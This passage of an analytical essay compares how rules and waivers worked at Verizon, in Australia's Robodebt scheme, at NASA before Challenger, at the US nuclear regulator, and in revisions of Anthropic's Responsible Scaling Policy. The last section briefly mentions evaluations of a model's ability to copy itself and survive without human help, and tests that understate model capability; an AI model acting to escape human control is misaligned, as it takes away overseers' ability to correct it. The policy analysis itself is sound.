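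Under Verizon's policy, an employee who accumulated enough "chargeable absences" moved onto a disciplinary step, and further absences could lead to dismissal. Baker Donelson's *Class action settlement in Verizon ADA case continues EEOC trend* (2011) lists exceptions for certified family and medical leave, jury or military duty, a death in the immediate family and excused time without pay. Verizon had therefore decided in advance which reasons counted, as it should under Kaplow's account of detailed rules, but its list left out disability. If an employee with epilepsy had used up her medical leave, or had not worked there long enough to qualify for it, no exception covered a day in hospital.

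The EEOC alleged that 24 Verizon subsidiaries had refused accommodations to hundreds of unionised employees and had disciplined or dismissed them, according to Workforce, a publication for personnel managers. Verizon agreed to pay $20 million, which the legal news site JD Supra described as the largest settlement of a single disability discrimination lawsuit in the EEOC's history. The company admitted no wrongdoing. The case never went to trial, so no court examined how many of the absences Verizon should have excused.

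Verizon also agreed to add exceptions for disability to its attendance policy. It would consider giving disabled employees extra leave, according to ABA Journal's *Verizon to Pay Record $20M, Change Attendance Policy to Settle ADA Case*. Gutman, a professor at the Florida Institute of Technology, noted that the agreement would last three years. It covered union-represented staff in Verizon's landline telephone division.

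A clerk could apply the old exceptions by checking a certificate, but not the new one, because whether extra leave is reasonable depends on the illness, the job and how much leave the employee has already had. *Verizon to pay $20 million to settle U.S. lawsuit over its policies* (Los Angeles Times, 2011) quotes the EEOC's general counsel, P. David Lopez, stressing the need for an "individualized interactive process" to decide each case. Verizon told the newspaper that the settlement gave it clearer guidance on when to grant additional leave and that the earlier lack of guidance was a significant reason for settling. The settlement restored judgement for only one class of absences, and the rest were still counted as before.

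Someone still has to exercise that judgement well. In a later disability case, EEOC officials criticised Verizon for inviting an employee to resign and reapply six months later, according to a press release reposted as *EEOC settles failure to acommodate suit* (2024).

### Absences that American employers may not count

Federal law now protects several kinds of absence from a no-fault policy.

| Federal law | Absences it protects | Main limits |
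|---|---|---|
| Family and Medical Leave Act | Up to 12 weeks a year for a serious illness, a new child, or the care of a seriously ill child, spouse or parent | Employers with at least 50 staff; employees with a year's service and enough hours |
| Americans with Disabilities Act | Time off that an employee needs as a reasonable accommodation | Employers with at least 15 staff; no undue hardship |
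| Pregnant Workers Fairness Act | Time off needed as a reasonable accommodation for pregnancy, childbirth or a related condition | Employers with at least 15 staff; no undue hardship |
| Uniformed Services Employment and Reemployment Rights Act | Military service and training | Usually five years in total with one employer |
| Jury System Improvement Act | Service on a federal jury | Permanent employees; separate state laws cover most state juries |

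The Labor Department's regulations expressly forbid employers from counting family and medical leave under a no-fault policy. The other laws have much the same effect because they forbid employers from penalising people for using the protection. The disability law is the least predictable, since courts do not generally require an employer to accept an indefinite absence.

Outside these categories, federal law lets most private employers count an absence for an ordinary cold or a car that would not start. Many states and cities protect some sick days. Since 2023, New York has also expressly prohibited employers from giving attendance points for absences that any federal, state or local law protects.

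### How Robodebt turned tax records into debts

Verizon's records were accurate, as far as anyone has shown. The employees had been absent, and the dispute was over whether their absences should count. The Australian government's records, by contrast, were often wrong about whether a breach had occurred.

Australian welfare benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. During Robodebt, people on benefits declared these earnings to Centrelink, then the payments service of the Department of Human Services. Employers separately told the tax office how much they had paid each employee, usually as a total for the year. A gap between the two figures may mean someone hid earnings, but it has many innocent explanations.

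The government set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, which reported on the scheme in July 2023. Its overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), describes how the department used to handle these gaps. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the person and, if the gap remained, asked the employer for detailed pay information. The department could raise a debt only after these checks.

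Robodebt began with pilots in 2015 and went fully online in September 2016. It replaced most of this work with an automated process:

1. Computers compared the pay reported to the tax office with the earnings the person had declared.
2. If the figures differed, the department sent a letter telling the person to go online and explain.
3. If the person did not reply, agreed with the tax figure or failed to explain the difference, the software divided the pay evenly among the fortnights in the period that the employer had given. This was often the whole financial year.
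4. Wherever the averaged income was too high for the benefit paid in that fortnight, the software treated the difference as a debt. The department could add a penalty of 10%.
5. The department recovered the money from the person's current benefits or tax refund, or sent in debt collectors.

The first plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. The government expected the package of measures that included this plan to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Most of the savings depended on Robodebt running with little human involvement. By late 2016 the department was sending 20,000 notices a week, as many as the files its staff had previously reviewed in a year.

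Looking beyond those 20,000 files was reasonable, since hundreds of thousands of discrepancies went unexamined each year and some were real overpayments. But the Royal Commission thought the old reviews had probably already found most of the money, because officers had picked the most promising files. Random inspections in Gujarat similarly uncovered many breaches but few new extreme polluters.

### An example of income averaging

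Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the financial year, then loses her job and claims a benefit in the second half. She earns A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13. She truthfully declares no earnings while on the benefit. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the whole year.

| | Each fortnight in work (13) | Each fortnight on benefit (13) |
|---|---|---|
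| What she earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What she declared | Nothing required | A$0 |
| What averaging assigned to her | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Apparent undeclared income | None | A$1,000 |

The averaged record contains A$13,000 of undeclared income that she never received while on the benefit. Under a simplified benefit of A$500 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (the actual rates were different), an income of A$1,000 would reduce the benefit by A$450. The software would therefore calculate an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total. With the 10% penalty, she would be billed A$6,435 despite owing nothing.

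The result depends on the dates the employer gave. If it had reported that she worked only in the first half of the year, averaging would have assigned A$2,000 to each fortnight in work and nothing to the others, and she would have owed nothing. But the tax office did not need employers to give exact dates, and even exact dates would not have helped a casual worker whose hours changed from one fortnight to the next. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by an expert witness to the Royal Commission, points out that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

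Averaging could also clear someone who had cheated. Under the simplified benefit, a man who hid A$2,600 earned in one fortnight would have been overpaid by A$500. Averaged over the year, his earnings would be A$100 a fortnight, which is within the allowance, so the software would calculate no debt.

This undermines the usual argument for strict penalties, that people behave better when they know a breach will be punished. The woman in the example, who declared her income truthfully, would owe exactly as much as someone who had earned A$1,000 every fortnight while on the benefit and concealed it.

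### Why people could not correct the record

The government presented averaging as a last resort for people who had not supplied better information, but the scheme made that information hard to supply. The department asked about earnings up to five years earlier, although it had advised people on its website to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had gone out of business. The department deliberately left the telephone number of its compliance division off the letters to push people towards the website, where uploading documents often failed.

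Many people never saw a letter, because the department wrote to old addresses or to online accounts they no longer checked. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people contacted the department. Others went online, recognised the annual total as correct and confirmed it. Nobody warned them that the software would spread the total over weeks in which they had not worked. According to the department's figures for 27 January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online process.

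The software also sometimes counted earnings twice because it failed to recognise that two versions of an employer's name belonged to the same business. It sometimes deleted income that people had already declared. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so recipients could not see which of these mistakes had affected them.

The department in effect treated a failure to reply as proof of a debt. Someone who had moved house and didn't respond could end up owing several thousand dollars, whereas in Karnataka officials' inaction had protected health workers who were probably absent without a good reason.

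### The ruling on legality and the compensation

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, saw the central problem before the scheme began. In late 2014, they advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, because the law based benefits on actual fortnightly income. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and claimed that no new legislation was necessary.

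The government changed course only after two people challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. That September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without evidence that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the period the employer had reported. In November the court declared in *Amato* that averaged income information could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. The Royal Commission later called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", words the prime minister quoted in a statement on the day of the report (Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*).

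The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services about the scheme while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared. It found that in 2017 another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about government. The report cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. The Commission referred nobody for prosecution, because there was too little admissible evidence.

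The scheme affected more than 440,000 people, according to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*. The government announced in 2020 that it would refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and write off A$1.751 billion in debts. The larger sum appears to include the refunds, so the two should not be added together. The Independent gives a single figure of A$1.76 billion for debts "cancelled and refunded".

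Compensation came separately, through a class action settlement of A$112 million that the Federal Court approved in 2021. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes the money as interest for certain members of the group. According to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*, 54% of recipients got less than A$300 and one in four got less than A$50.

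The claimants' lawyers appealed in 2024, and the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. The court approved the settlement on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* reports that about 125,000 people had registered and will share the money. That is an average of A$3,800 each before any deductions. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) excludes group members who did not register by 6 March 2026. Most of the people affected will therefore get nothing from the new settlement, and people who missed a letter have again lost money.

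The amounts may still change. In August 2026 the company that financed the lawsuit went to the appeals court over its own payout (Caulfield 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*). The government has also planned a law to exempt the payments from tax and from the income tests for benefits, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Including the cancelled debts, the total redress is about A$2.4 billion, more than the A$1.7 billion the original package was supposed to save.

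### What a power to waive would have cured

The obvious remedy at Verizon was to let managers excuse absences. The employees had been absent for a good reason, but nobody had the authority to take it into account. If managers had used that power fairly to excuse absences related to disability, they would have prevented most of the harm the EEOC alleged. An internal appeal would have achieved little under the same policy, because an appeals officer could only have confirmed that the count of absences was correct.

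A waiver fits Robodebt less well. An official who waives a debt accepts that it exists and decides not to collect it, but the woman in the example never owed anything. She would have had to ask to be excused for something she had not done, and the false entry might have stayed on her file. The official would also have needed a way to tell her from someone who had hidden income, and without payslips she might have seemed no more credible.

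Waivers would also have missed everyone who did not ask. If 40% of people make contact, as in the pilots, even an official who grants every justified request leaves about 60% of the false debts in place. This assumes that people who make contact are no more likely than others to have a false debt.

The compliance officers whom Robodebt removed had mainly checked facts, and their power to forgive debts is not relevant here. They asked employers what a person had earned and when, so they could reject a false record before it did harm. A regime can keep that check and still apply penalties without exception once the facts are established. The department could have required confirmation of fortnightly pay for every debt and then collected each one strictly. It would have raised far fewer debts, but that is little reason to object if the missing debts were false.

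In Australia, a power to waive debts would have been of some use for people who really had been overpaid. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) doubted that many of these debts were large enough to justify disrupting people's lives years later, and some may have cost more to recover than they were worth. A fixed minimum for recovery could have excluded the smallest debts without any discretion. Severe hardship is harder to define in advance, and for these cases the Commission recommended that staff consider each person's circumstances before starting recovery.

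### Appeals instead of prior waivers

Appeals are another way to combine automatic penalties with human judgement. The penalty is based on the record alone unless the person objects, in which case someone outside the office that imposed it hears the objection. A supervisor who works beside the employee does not take part in the decision, which reduces the pressure that made the nurse scheme in Udaipur fail. Hearings take up time only in disputed cases.

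Robodebt allowed an appeal of this kind to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviews government decisions. Several of its members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. But few people could use the appeal, because they first had to work out how the department had calculated the debt. When someone won, the department followed the tribunal's directions in that case but kept averaging everyone else's income. The department did not appeal against the rulings, though doing so might have settled the question years earlier. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same problem could not rely on them.

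The Commission's recommendations address most of these weaknesses. Departments should explain automated decisions in plain language and publish the rules behind them so that independent experts can examine them. Staff should not start or continue recovering a debt while a person disputes it, unless the law expressly allows this. The tribunal's successor should publish important first-level rulings on social security, and officials should alert senior managers to such cases. A successful appeal could then lead the department to correct its method as well as the individual debt.

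Suspending recovery during an appeal lets people who owe money delay payment by objecting. The delay matters less for a welfare debt, which the government can still collect a few months later, than for a penalty meant to stop a continuing danger. A factory that keeps discharging poison while it appeals may do damage that a later fine can't repair.

Appeals also work only if most of the original decisions are right. If the department sends out 20,000 debt notices a week and 1% are wrong, a tribunal has at most 200 false debts a week to correct. If half are wrong, there are 10,000 false debts a week. Even if only one in ten of the people affected appeals, the tribunal gets 1,000 new cases a week, and the other 9,000 people pay or go into arrears. A department can estimate its error rate by checking a few hundred debts against payslips before it sends out the rest. Robodebt went national in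 September 2016 without a proper evaluation of its pilots.

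## Safety waivers at NASA and the US nuclear regulator

People who run spacecraft and nuclear reactors sometimes get permission to carry on without meeting a safety requirement, even though a fatal accident, unlike a false debt, can't be reversed. At NASA, the US space agency, a manager waived the same restriction for six space shuttle flights in a row. On the next flight, on 28 January 1986, the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch and all seven people on board died. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also lets reactors run outside the terms of their licences, but usually for a few days at most, and it publishes each decision.

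### The launch constraint on the booster joints

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle. "Field joints" connected the segments of each booster, and another joint connected the nozzle. Two rubber O-rings in each joint kept the hot gas inside, with the secondary ring as a backup in case the primary one failed. Morton Thiokol made the rocket motors, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center supervised its work.

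Hot gas had damaged some rings on earlier flights, but Thiokol found worse damage when it took apart a nozzle joint from flight 51-B on 25 June 1985. The primary ring had never sealed, and the gas had eroded it by 0.171 inches, although NASA had put the worst possible case at 0.090 inches. The gas had also eroded the secondary ring by 0.032 inches. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Marshall responded by placing a "launch constraint" on the shuttle.

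A 1980 Marshall memo defined these constraints. A serious problem blocked further launches until engineers had resolved it or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, told the Presidential Commission that he had decided to impose this constraint. He could also lift it, and did so for flights 51-F, 51-I, 51-J, 61-A, 61-B and 61-C.

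### The justification for flying

Marshall recorded its reasons for letting 51-F fly. A leak check would confirm that the secondary ring was in place. In tests, rings had still sealed after losing 0.125 inches, and a mathematical model predicted that the secondary ring would lose at most 0.075 inches. Mulloy also testified that Marshall had doubled the leak-check pressure to 200 pounds per square inch, which would expose a primary ring that could not seal.

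Under the 1980 memo, Marshall needed grounds to believe that the damage would not happen again. Most of the written justification instead concerned whether the shuttle would survive if the damage recurred. Mulloy expected the stronger leak check to prevent a recurrence, but he acknowledged that one was possible.

The safety margin was also less certain than it looked. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that the erosion model was an average drawn through scattered data, so actual erosion could easily be twice the prediction. Doubling the predicted 0.075 inches gives 0.150 inches, more than the rings had survived in the tests. Mulloy replied that Marshall had checked the model against experiments and extended it to cover a primary ring that failed to seal.

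The leak check could also blow holes in the putty that protected the rings, letting hot gas through. At the original test pressure of 50 pounds per square inch, 12% of flights had damage in the nozzle joint, compared with 56% at 100 pounds and 88% at 200 pounds. These percentages are rough because the shuttle had flown only about two dozen times, but Mulloy agreed that the check was one cause of the holes. Marshall was therefore relying on a test that probably made the damage more frequent.

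The waivers may also have slowed the search for a permanent repair. Kydland and Prescott's argument about anticipated leniency applies to the people who were supposed to replace the rubber ring. While the shuttle kept flying, Thiokol had less reason to hurry. In October 1985 one of its managers, Robert Ebeling, began a report on the repair team with the word "HELP!" and complained that the team faced delays "by every possible means". The Commission did not establish that the waivers caused these delays, and Thiokol had been slow to finish tests even before the constraint existed.

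### Who knew about the constraint

NASA reviewed each flight at several levels before launch. Mulloy worked at Level III, Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, at Level II, and Jesse Moore, the headquarters official responsible for space flight, at Level I. NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to Level II. The Presidential Commission found that neither Aldrich nor Moore knew about the constraint, the reason for it or the six waivers when they reviewed Challenger's last flight, 51-L. Mulloy testified that "everyone" had known about the joint problem, but the Commission found no mention of the constraint or the waivers in any of the briefing documents for these reviews.

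Headquarters did know about the damage itself. On 19 August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall gave officials there a detailed history of it and concluded that the shuttle was safe to fly. The Commission thought this briefing alone should have led NASA to fix the problem before the next flight. Senior officials might therefore have approved the waivers if Mulloy had reported them.

By the time of 51-L, Marshall's records no longer showed an open constraint. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, said that in December 1985 Marshall's director of engineering wanted to clear problems that had been open for more than six months. Thiokol, which was still looking for a repair, asked Marshall to close the file on the rings. When the Commission's chairman asked why, Russell said he had been "asked to do it."

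On 23 January 1986, five days before the launch, someone at Marshall entered the problem as closed. Mulloy said this was a mistake and that he had rejected Thiokol's request. Because of the entry, the quality staff did not raise the constraint at the review, and Challenger flew without a recorded waiver. In the terms used for the clinic, this was closer to reclassification than to exemption, since the record showed the problem as solved and contained no decision to tolerate it. Mulloy testified that he would have made the same launch decision if the entry had been correct.

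Enforcing the launch constraint instead of waiving it might not have prevented the Challenger accident, because Marshall had recorded the constraint only for the nozzle joint, and the joint that failed was a field joint. If Mulloy had enforced it, the shuttle would have stayed on the ground until Marshall had dealt with the nozzle joint, but flights could then have resumed with the field joint unchanged. Roger Boisjoly, another Thiokol engineer, had warned his managers in writing on 31 July 1985 that a similar failure in a field joint could cost lives.

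### Vaughan's account of normalisation

The Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risks because nothing had gone wrong so far. Feynman compared this to "a kind of Russian roulette". The Commission also called the series of waivers "strange" and criticised managers for not passing on what they knew.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began her research on the accident believing it was a case of misconduct. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how she checked three of the most controversial rule violations in the Commission's report against NASA's own procedures and found that the managers had followed the rules. She concluded that the accident resulted from "mistake, not misconduct".

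Part of the disagreement was about the word "waive". *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of Vaughan's work by the consultancy Aerossurance, reports that Commission members interpreted waiving, a formal NASA procedure, as reckless disregard for requirements. In *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan told Columbia Magazine that the Commission did not understand how NASA's managers made decisions because it did not understand the language they used.

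Vaughan called the process she found the "normalization of deviance". In her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, it is a cycle with five steps:

1. Engineers see a sign of danger.
2. The organisation officially acknowledges it.
3. Engineers review the evidence.
4. The organisation officially accepts the risk.
5. The shuttle flies.

When new damage appeared, engineers compared it with what they had accepted the last time, so the standard could loosen considerably without anyone deciding to abandon it. The designers of the joint had expected no erosion. By March 1984 Marshall was willing to accept up to 0.090 inches of erosion. In July 1985, after a ring had lost 0.171 inches, NASA attributed the damage to a weak leak check and kept flying.

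Vaughan and the Commission agree about much of this, including that managers had come to treat erosion as an acceptable risk, but they disagree about whether the managers knowingly broke the rules. Both may be partly right. Mulloy had the authority to lift the constraint, so the waivers could have been properly issued even if Marshall broke the separate rule about informing Level II.

The disagreement matters for reform. Stricter enforcement might have saved the crew if managers ignored the rules, but it would have changed little if they followed them. In that case, NASA needed a different procedure, such as one that compared each flight with the original design.

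Other evidence suggests that some insiders did not regard the damage as normal. Ebeling came to think Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had solved the problem, although he admitted he had not told "the right people". On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying in temperatures below 53°F, and its managers overruled them. But Thiokol had repeatedly certified that the boosters were ready to fly, and Boisjoly told the Commission that he had been comfortable with flying under normal conditions. Vaughan's account seems to fit the reviews of 1984 and early 1985 better than the final months.

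The pattern recurred without Mulloy or the rings. In 2003 a piece of foam insulation damaged the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch, and the shuttle broke apart on its return, killing another seven people. Vaughan worked with the board that investigated the loss, and its report echoed the findings on Challenger.

### Why a reactor may stay outside its licence

An American nuclear plant's licence includes "technical specifications", which list the equipment that must be working and how long the operator has to repair it if it fails. If the repair takes longer, the operator must take a prescribed action, such as shutting down the reactor.

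Shutting down a reactor carries its own risks. The NRC considers a reactor safest when it is either running at power or fully shut down, and moving between the two can increase the risk. A sudden shutdown during a storm can also worsen an electricity shortage. When NASA postponed a launch, it lost time and money, but the crew stayed on the ground. In the simple test for waivers, refusing a good request therefore does more harm at a reactor, because it may endanger the public as well as cost the operator money.

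For such cases the NRC can issue a notice of enforcement discretion, in which it agrees not to enforce a particular licence condition for a limited time. NRC's *Enforcement Manual, Appendix F, Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2023) sets out the procedure:

1. The operator contacts the NRC as early as possible. If there is enough time to amend the licence, even through an emergency amendment, it must do that instead.
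2. The operator explains which condition it will violate, why it could not reasonably have avoided the problem, what caused it and how long the repair will take. It must also describe what it will do in the meantime to reduce the risk, and its own safety reviewers must approve the request.
3. The NRC's analysts make their own assessment of the risk, and an inspector stationed at the plant checks the operator's claims as far as possible.
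4. The head of the NRC's regional office, or a senior official acting for him or her, decides. Approval also requires the agreement of managers at headquarters.
5. The operator submits a written request within two working days of asking by telephone, and the NRC replies in writing within another two.

The operator must justify its request, and the NRC has no obligation to grant it. The repair deadline stays in force while officials consider the request. If they have not decided by the deadline, the operator must do what the licence requires, so in this respect the consequence is automatic.

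The NRC also rules out some requests. An operator cannot use a notice to carry out planned maintenance, exceed a safety limit in its licence or excuse a violation that has already happened. It cannot ask for one after the NRC has rejected a permanent change on the same technical grounds. Plants that the NRC has put under special oversight because of poor performance are not eligible. In an emergency, however, an operator may depart from the specifications without asking if it must act immediately to protect the public.

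### How long the relief lasts

A notice has no absolute time limit. In one passage of the manual, an operator that wants more than five days must explain why an emergency licence amendment would not be ready by then. The list of criteria sets this threshold at 72 hours. The NRC may extend a notice to finish reviewing an amendment, but it must do so before the notice expires and record its reasons. It may also end a notice early for any reason, and the operator then has six hours to say how it will return to compliance.

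The time limit is linked to a calculation of risk. Let C₁ be the yearly frequency of damage to the reactor core with the equipment out of service, C₀ the frequency with everything working, and t the length of the notice in years. The added probability of core damage is

(C₁ − C₀) × t.

Under the NRC's guidelines, a waiver should not raise the probability of core damage by more than 5 in 10 million. It should also not raise the probability of a large release of radioactive material before people nearby can evacuate by more than 5 in 100 million.

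Suppose a cooling pump fails at a nuclear plant at 8 a.m. on a Monday, and the plant's licence allows 72 hours for the repair. On Wednesday the staff discover that a replacement part will not arrive until Friday. They ask for 48 more hours, from 8 a.m. on Thursday to 8 a.m. on Saturday. Without the pump, the estimated frequency of core damage rises from 1 in 100,000 per year to 7 in 100,000 per year.

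| Length of notice | Added probability of core damage | Within the guideline? |
|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 3.3 in 10 million | Yes |
| 72 hours | 4.9 in 10 million | Yes |
| 5 days | 8.2 in 10 million | No |

If the NRC approves the request and the pump is still broken at 8 a.m. on Saturday, the operator must take the action the licence requires. The NRC also considers risks that the model cannot measure, so the guideline is not a strict pass mark. The guideline applies to each notice separately, so ten notices at the limit would add up to a risk of 5 in a million. Repeated requests therefore deserve attention even if each one looks harmless.

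### Publication and penalties

The NRC makes the operator's written request public and posts its letter granting or refusing the request on its website. The letter identifies the condition, when the relief ends and the main officials who took part. At NASA, even the Commission investigating the Challenger accident did not learn of the launch constraint until after its public hearings, when an investigator interviewing staff at Thiokol came across a report that led to Marshall's records.

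An operator that receives a notice still violates its licence, and the agency will normally take action over any earlier violations that led to the request, according to the NRC's *More About Notices of Enforcement Discretion*. If the pump in the example failed because the operator had skipped required maintenance, the NRC could let the reactor keep running and still penalise the operator. Its enforcement powers include formal notices of violation, fines and orders to change or suspend a licence.

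This separation partly answers Kydland and Prescott's objection to leniency. In their flood plain example, the equivalent would be for the government to build the levees but fine the people who had built houses on the plain. This would protect the houses without encouraging more of them, provided the fine was large enough and people expected to pay it.

The operator must also account for earlier requests by describing previous cases of the same problem and explaining whether it tried to change its licence. If the operator and the NRC disagree about whether a permanent change is necessary, the letter must record the disagreement and include a warning that the NRC may refuse similar requests in future. The paperwork is another modest deterrent, since the NRC estimates that a request takes 150 hours on average.

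The agency says it does not expect to issue notices often, but a low number would not prove that operators nearly always comply, because notices are only one way it can tolerate a breach. *Cumulative Effects of Regulation?*, a set of slides critical of the NRC, describes the notices as an exception because they involve a formal analysis, and says the agency accepts other breaches without one. Its examples include a plant that had failed to correct a fire protection problem and another that had not trained its fire brigade to use an elevator. Both received a "green" finding, the NRC's mildest grade.

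### Comparing the two designs

| | Launch constraint at NASA | NRC notice |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks | No separate applicant | The plant's operator |
| Who approves | The manager who imposed the constraint | A senior regional official, with agreement from headquarters |
| When relief ends | After one flight | At a stated time, usually within days |
| Who can see the decision | Project staff, but not the senior officials approving the launch | Anyone |
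| What happens after repeated requests | Approval six times in a row | The operator must explain earlier cases, and the NRC may refuse |

Mulloy's waivers also expired, since each covered a single flight. This was evidently not enough to restrain him, because he could renew them himself by finding that the latest damage was within previous experience. A deadline probably restrains an operator more if someone else decides whether to extend it and renewal requires new reasons.

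Publishing exemptions may not be enough either. In Karnataka, senior health officials could see every exemption but did nothing. The NRC's letters reach a wider audience, including residents and critics who don't need to stay on good terms with the operator, but someone still has to read them and object.

Two cases are not enough to tell which of these features mattered. The NRC is an outside regulator with legal powers over the companies that ask for relief, whereas Mulloy was responsible for the boosters whose constraint he lifted. The machines, the risks and the consequences of delay also differed. The comparison is also uneven because the Challenger case became famous after a disaster, while the NRC's notices are of interest here mainly for their design.

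The evidence about the two agencies also differs in kind. The Commission used documents and sworn testimony to reconstruct what NASA's managers had done. The NRC's manual describes what its officials are supposed to do, and they have not always followed it. In May 1994 the NRC discovered that its staff had been applying the policy on notices inconsistently. It set up a team to review the policy and recommend changes, and its Inspector General, who audits the agency independently, began a separate assessment.

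## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, can rewrite its own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, whereas a nuclear operator that wants to depart from its licence has to ask the regulator. Anthropic published nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026. It keeps a public log of revisions and has disclosed some of its lapses, so outsiders can follow how the rules and the promised consequences changed.

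### The if-then rule and the promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) presented the first version of the policy as a public commitment to "a concrete framework" for catastrophic risks, such as a model directly causing thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a model crossed a capability threshold, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). It described ASL-2 and the stricter ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them.

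In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's commitment "to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

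Unlike the pay of the teachers monitored by camera, this consequence was never automatic. A training run continues until someone stops it, and the people who would have had to do so worked for the company that wanted the model. Anthropic hoped the rule would still put pressure on its staff. In announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said the policy had made the company build better filters for dangerous biological and chemical requests, and had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months.

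### Two escape clauses

Version 1.0 of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. The example was a "clearly bad actor" developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when AI itself could help to prevent it. Such an emergency would be rare, and Anthropic could hardly arrange one.

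Version 2.0, from October 2024, replaced this with a clause about competitors. Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another leading developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. This applied only if the other developer's actions posed a serious risk to the world, so that Anthropic would add little to it. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including its own contribution, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. OpenAI's framework also has a clause about competitors.

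The second clause was much easier to meet, because a competitive industry usually includes a rival with weaker safeguards. Anthropic would also judge for itself whether the rival's safeguards were equivalent and whether its own additional risk was small. Williams and Freund point out that the clause, which was in a footnote, made all of the company's commitments conditional in principle. Anthropic never announced that it had used either clause, and changed the rules instead.

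### The lapses of 2024

When Anthropic published version 2.0 of the policy, it reviewed its first year under the policy and listed four ways it had fallen short of the full letter of the requirements. The list is in its log of updates (Anthropic, 2026). The last column of the table below applies the terms used for the clinic.

| What fell short | What Anthropic did about it | Route |
|---|---|---|
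| It finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline | Extended the interval to six months | Exemption, then amendment |
| It replaced the placeholder tests of autonomy named in the policy without first revising the policy | Clarified the ambiguous wording | Amendment in practice before amendment of the text |
| Some tests left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability | Began to track such gaps | Exemption for a fault in observation |
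| Tests in one area were not designed to give warning before a sixfold increase in scale | Replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates | Exemption, then amendment |

The late evaluations are the simplest case. Anthropic recorded the breach, explained that the extra time had produced better tests, and judged the risk to be minimal. It therefore granted itself a retroactive exemption, which the US nuclear regulator does not allow operators to seek.

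A grace period of a few days would have covered the delay, so the longer interval needs a separate justification. Anthropic's was that a three-month schedule made its teams put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. This is plausible, but a longer interval also gives a model more time to gain a dangerous ability before anyone tests for it. As another safeguard, the policy called for an assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of how much a developer has scaled up a model's training.

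The gaps in testing may matter more than the three days. The missing techniques included letting a model reason in writing before it answers and taking the best of several attempts. A model tested without them can look less able than it is. A crossed threshold could then go unrecorded, and no one would consider whether to grant an exemption. Anthropic believed this risk was low.

Version 2.0 also weakened a trigger. Under the first version, a model that showed a certain ability to copy itself and survive without human help would have required the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. The new version made this ability a "checkpoint" that led only to further evaluation and faster preparation. Anthropic said it no longer thought the ability, at the level it had first considered, called for ASL-3.

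### Insiders and the release of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic amended the policy twice shortly before ASL-3 took effect. On 31 March 2025, version 2.1 dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time Anthropic had models at the current one. The company explained that capability thresholds do not fall into neat groups and promised to reconsider the whole list whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Without the change, Anthropic would have needed to have the ASL-4 tests ready when ASL-3 took effect.

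The better-known amendment, version 2.2, took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. The ASL-3 security standard is meant to prevent the theft of a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. It had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning unusually skilled employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

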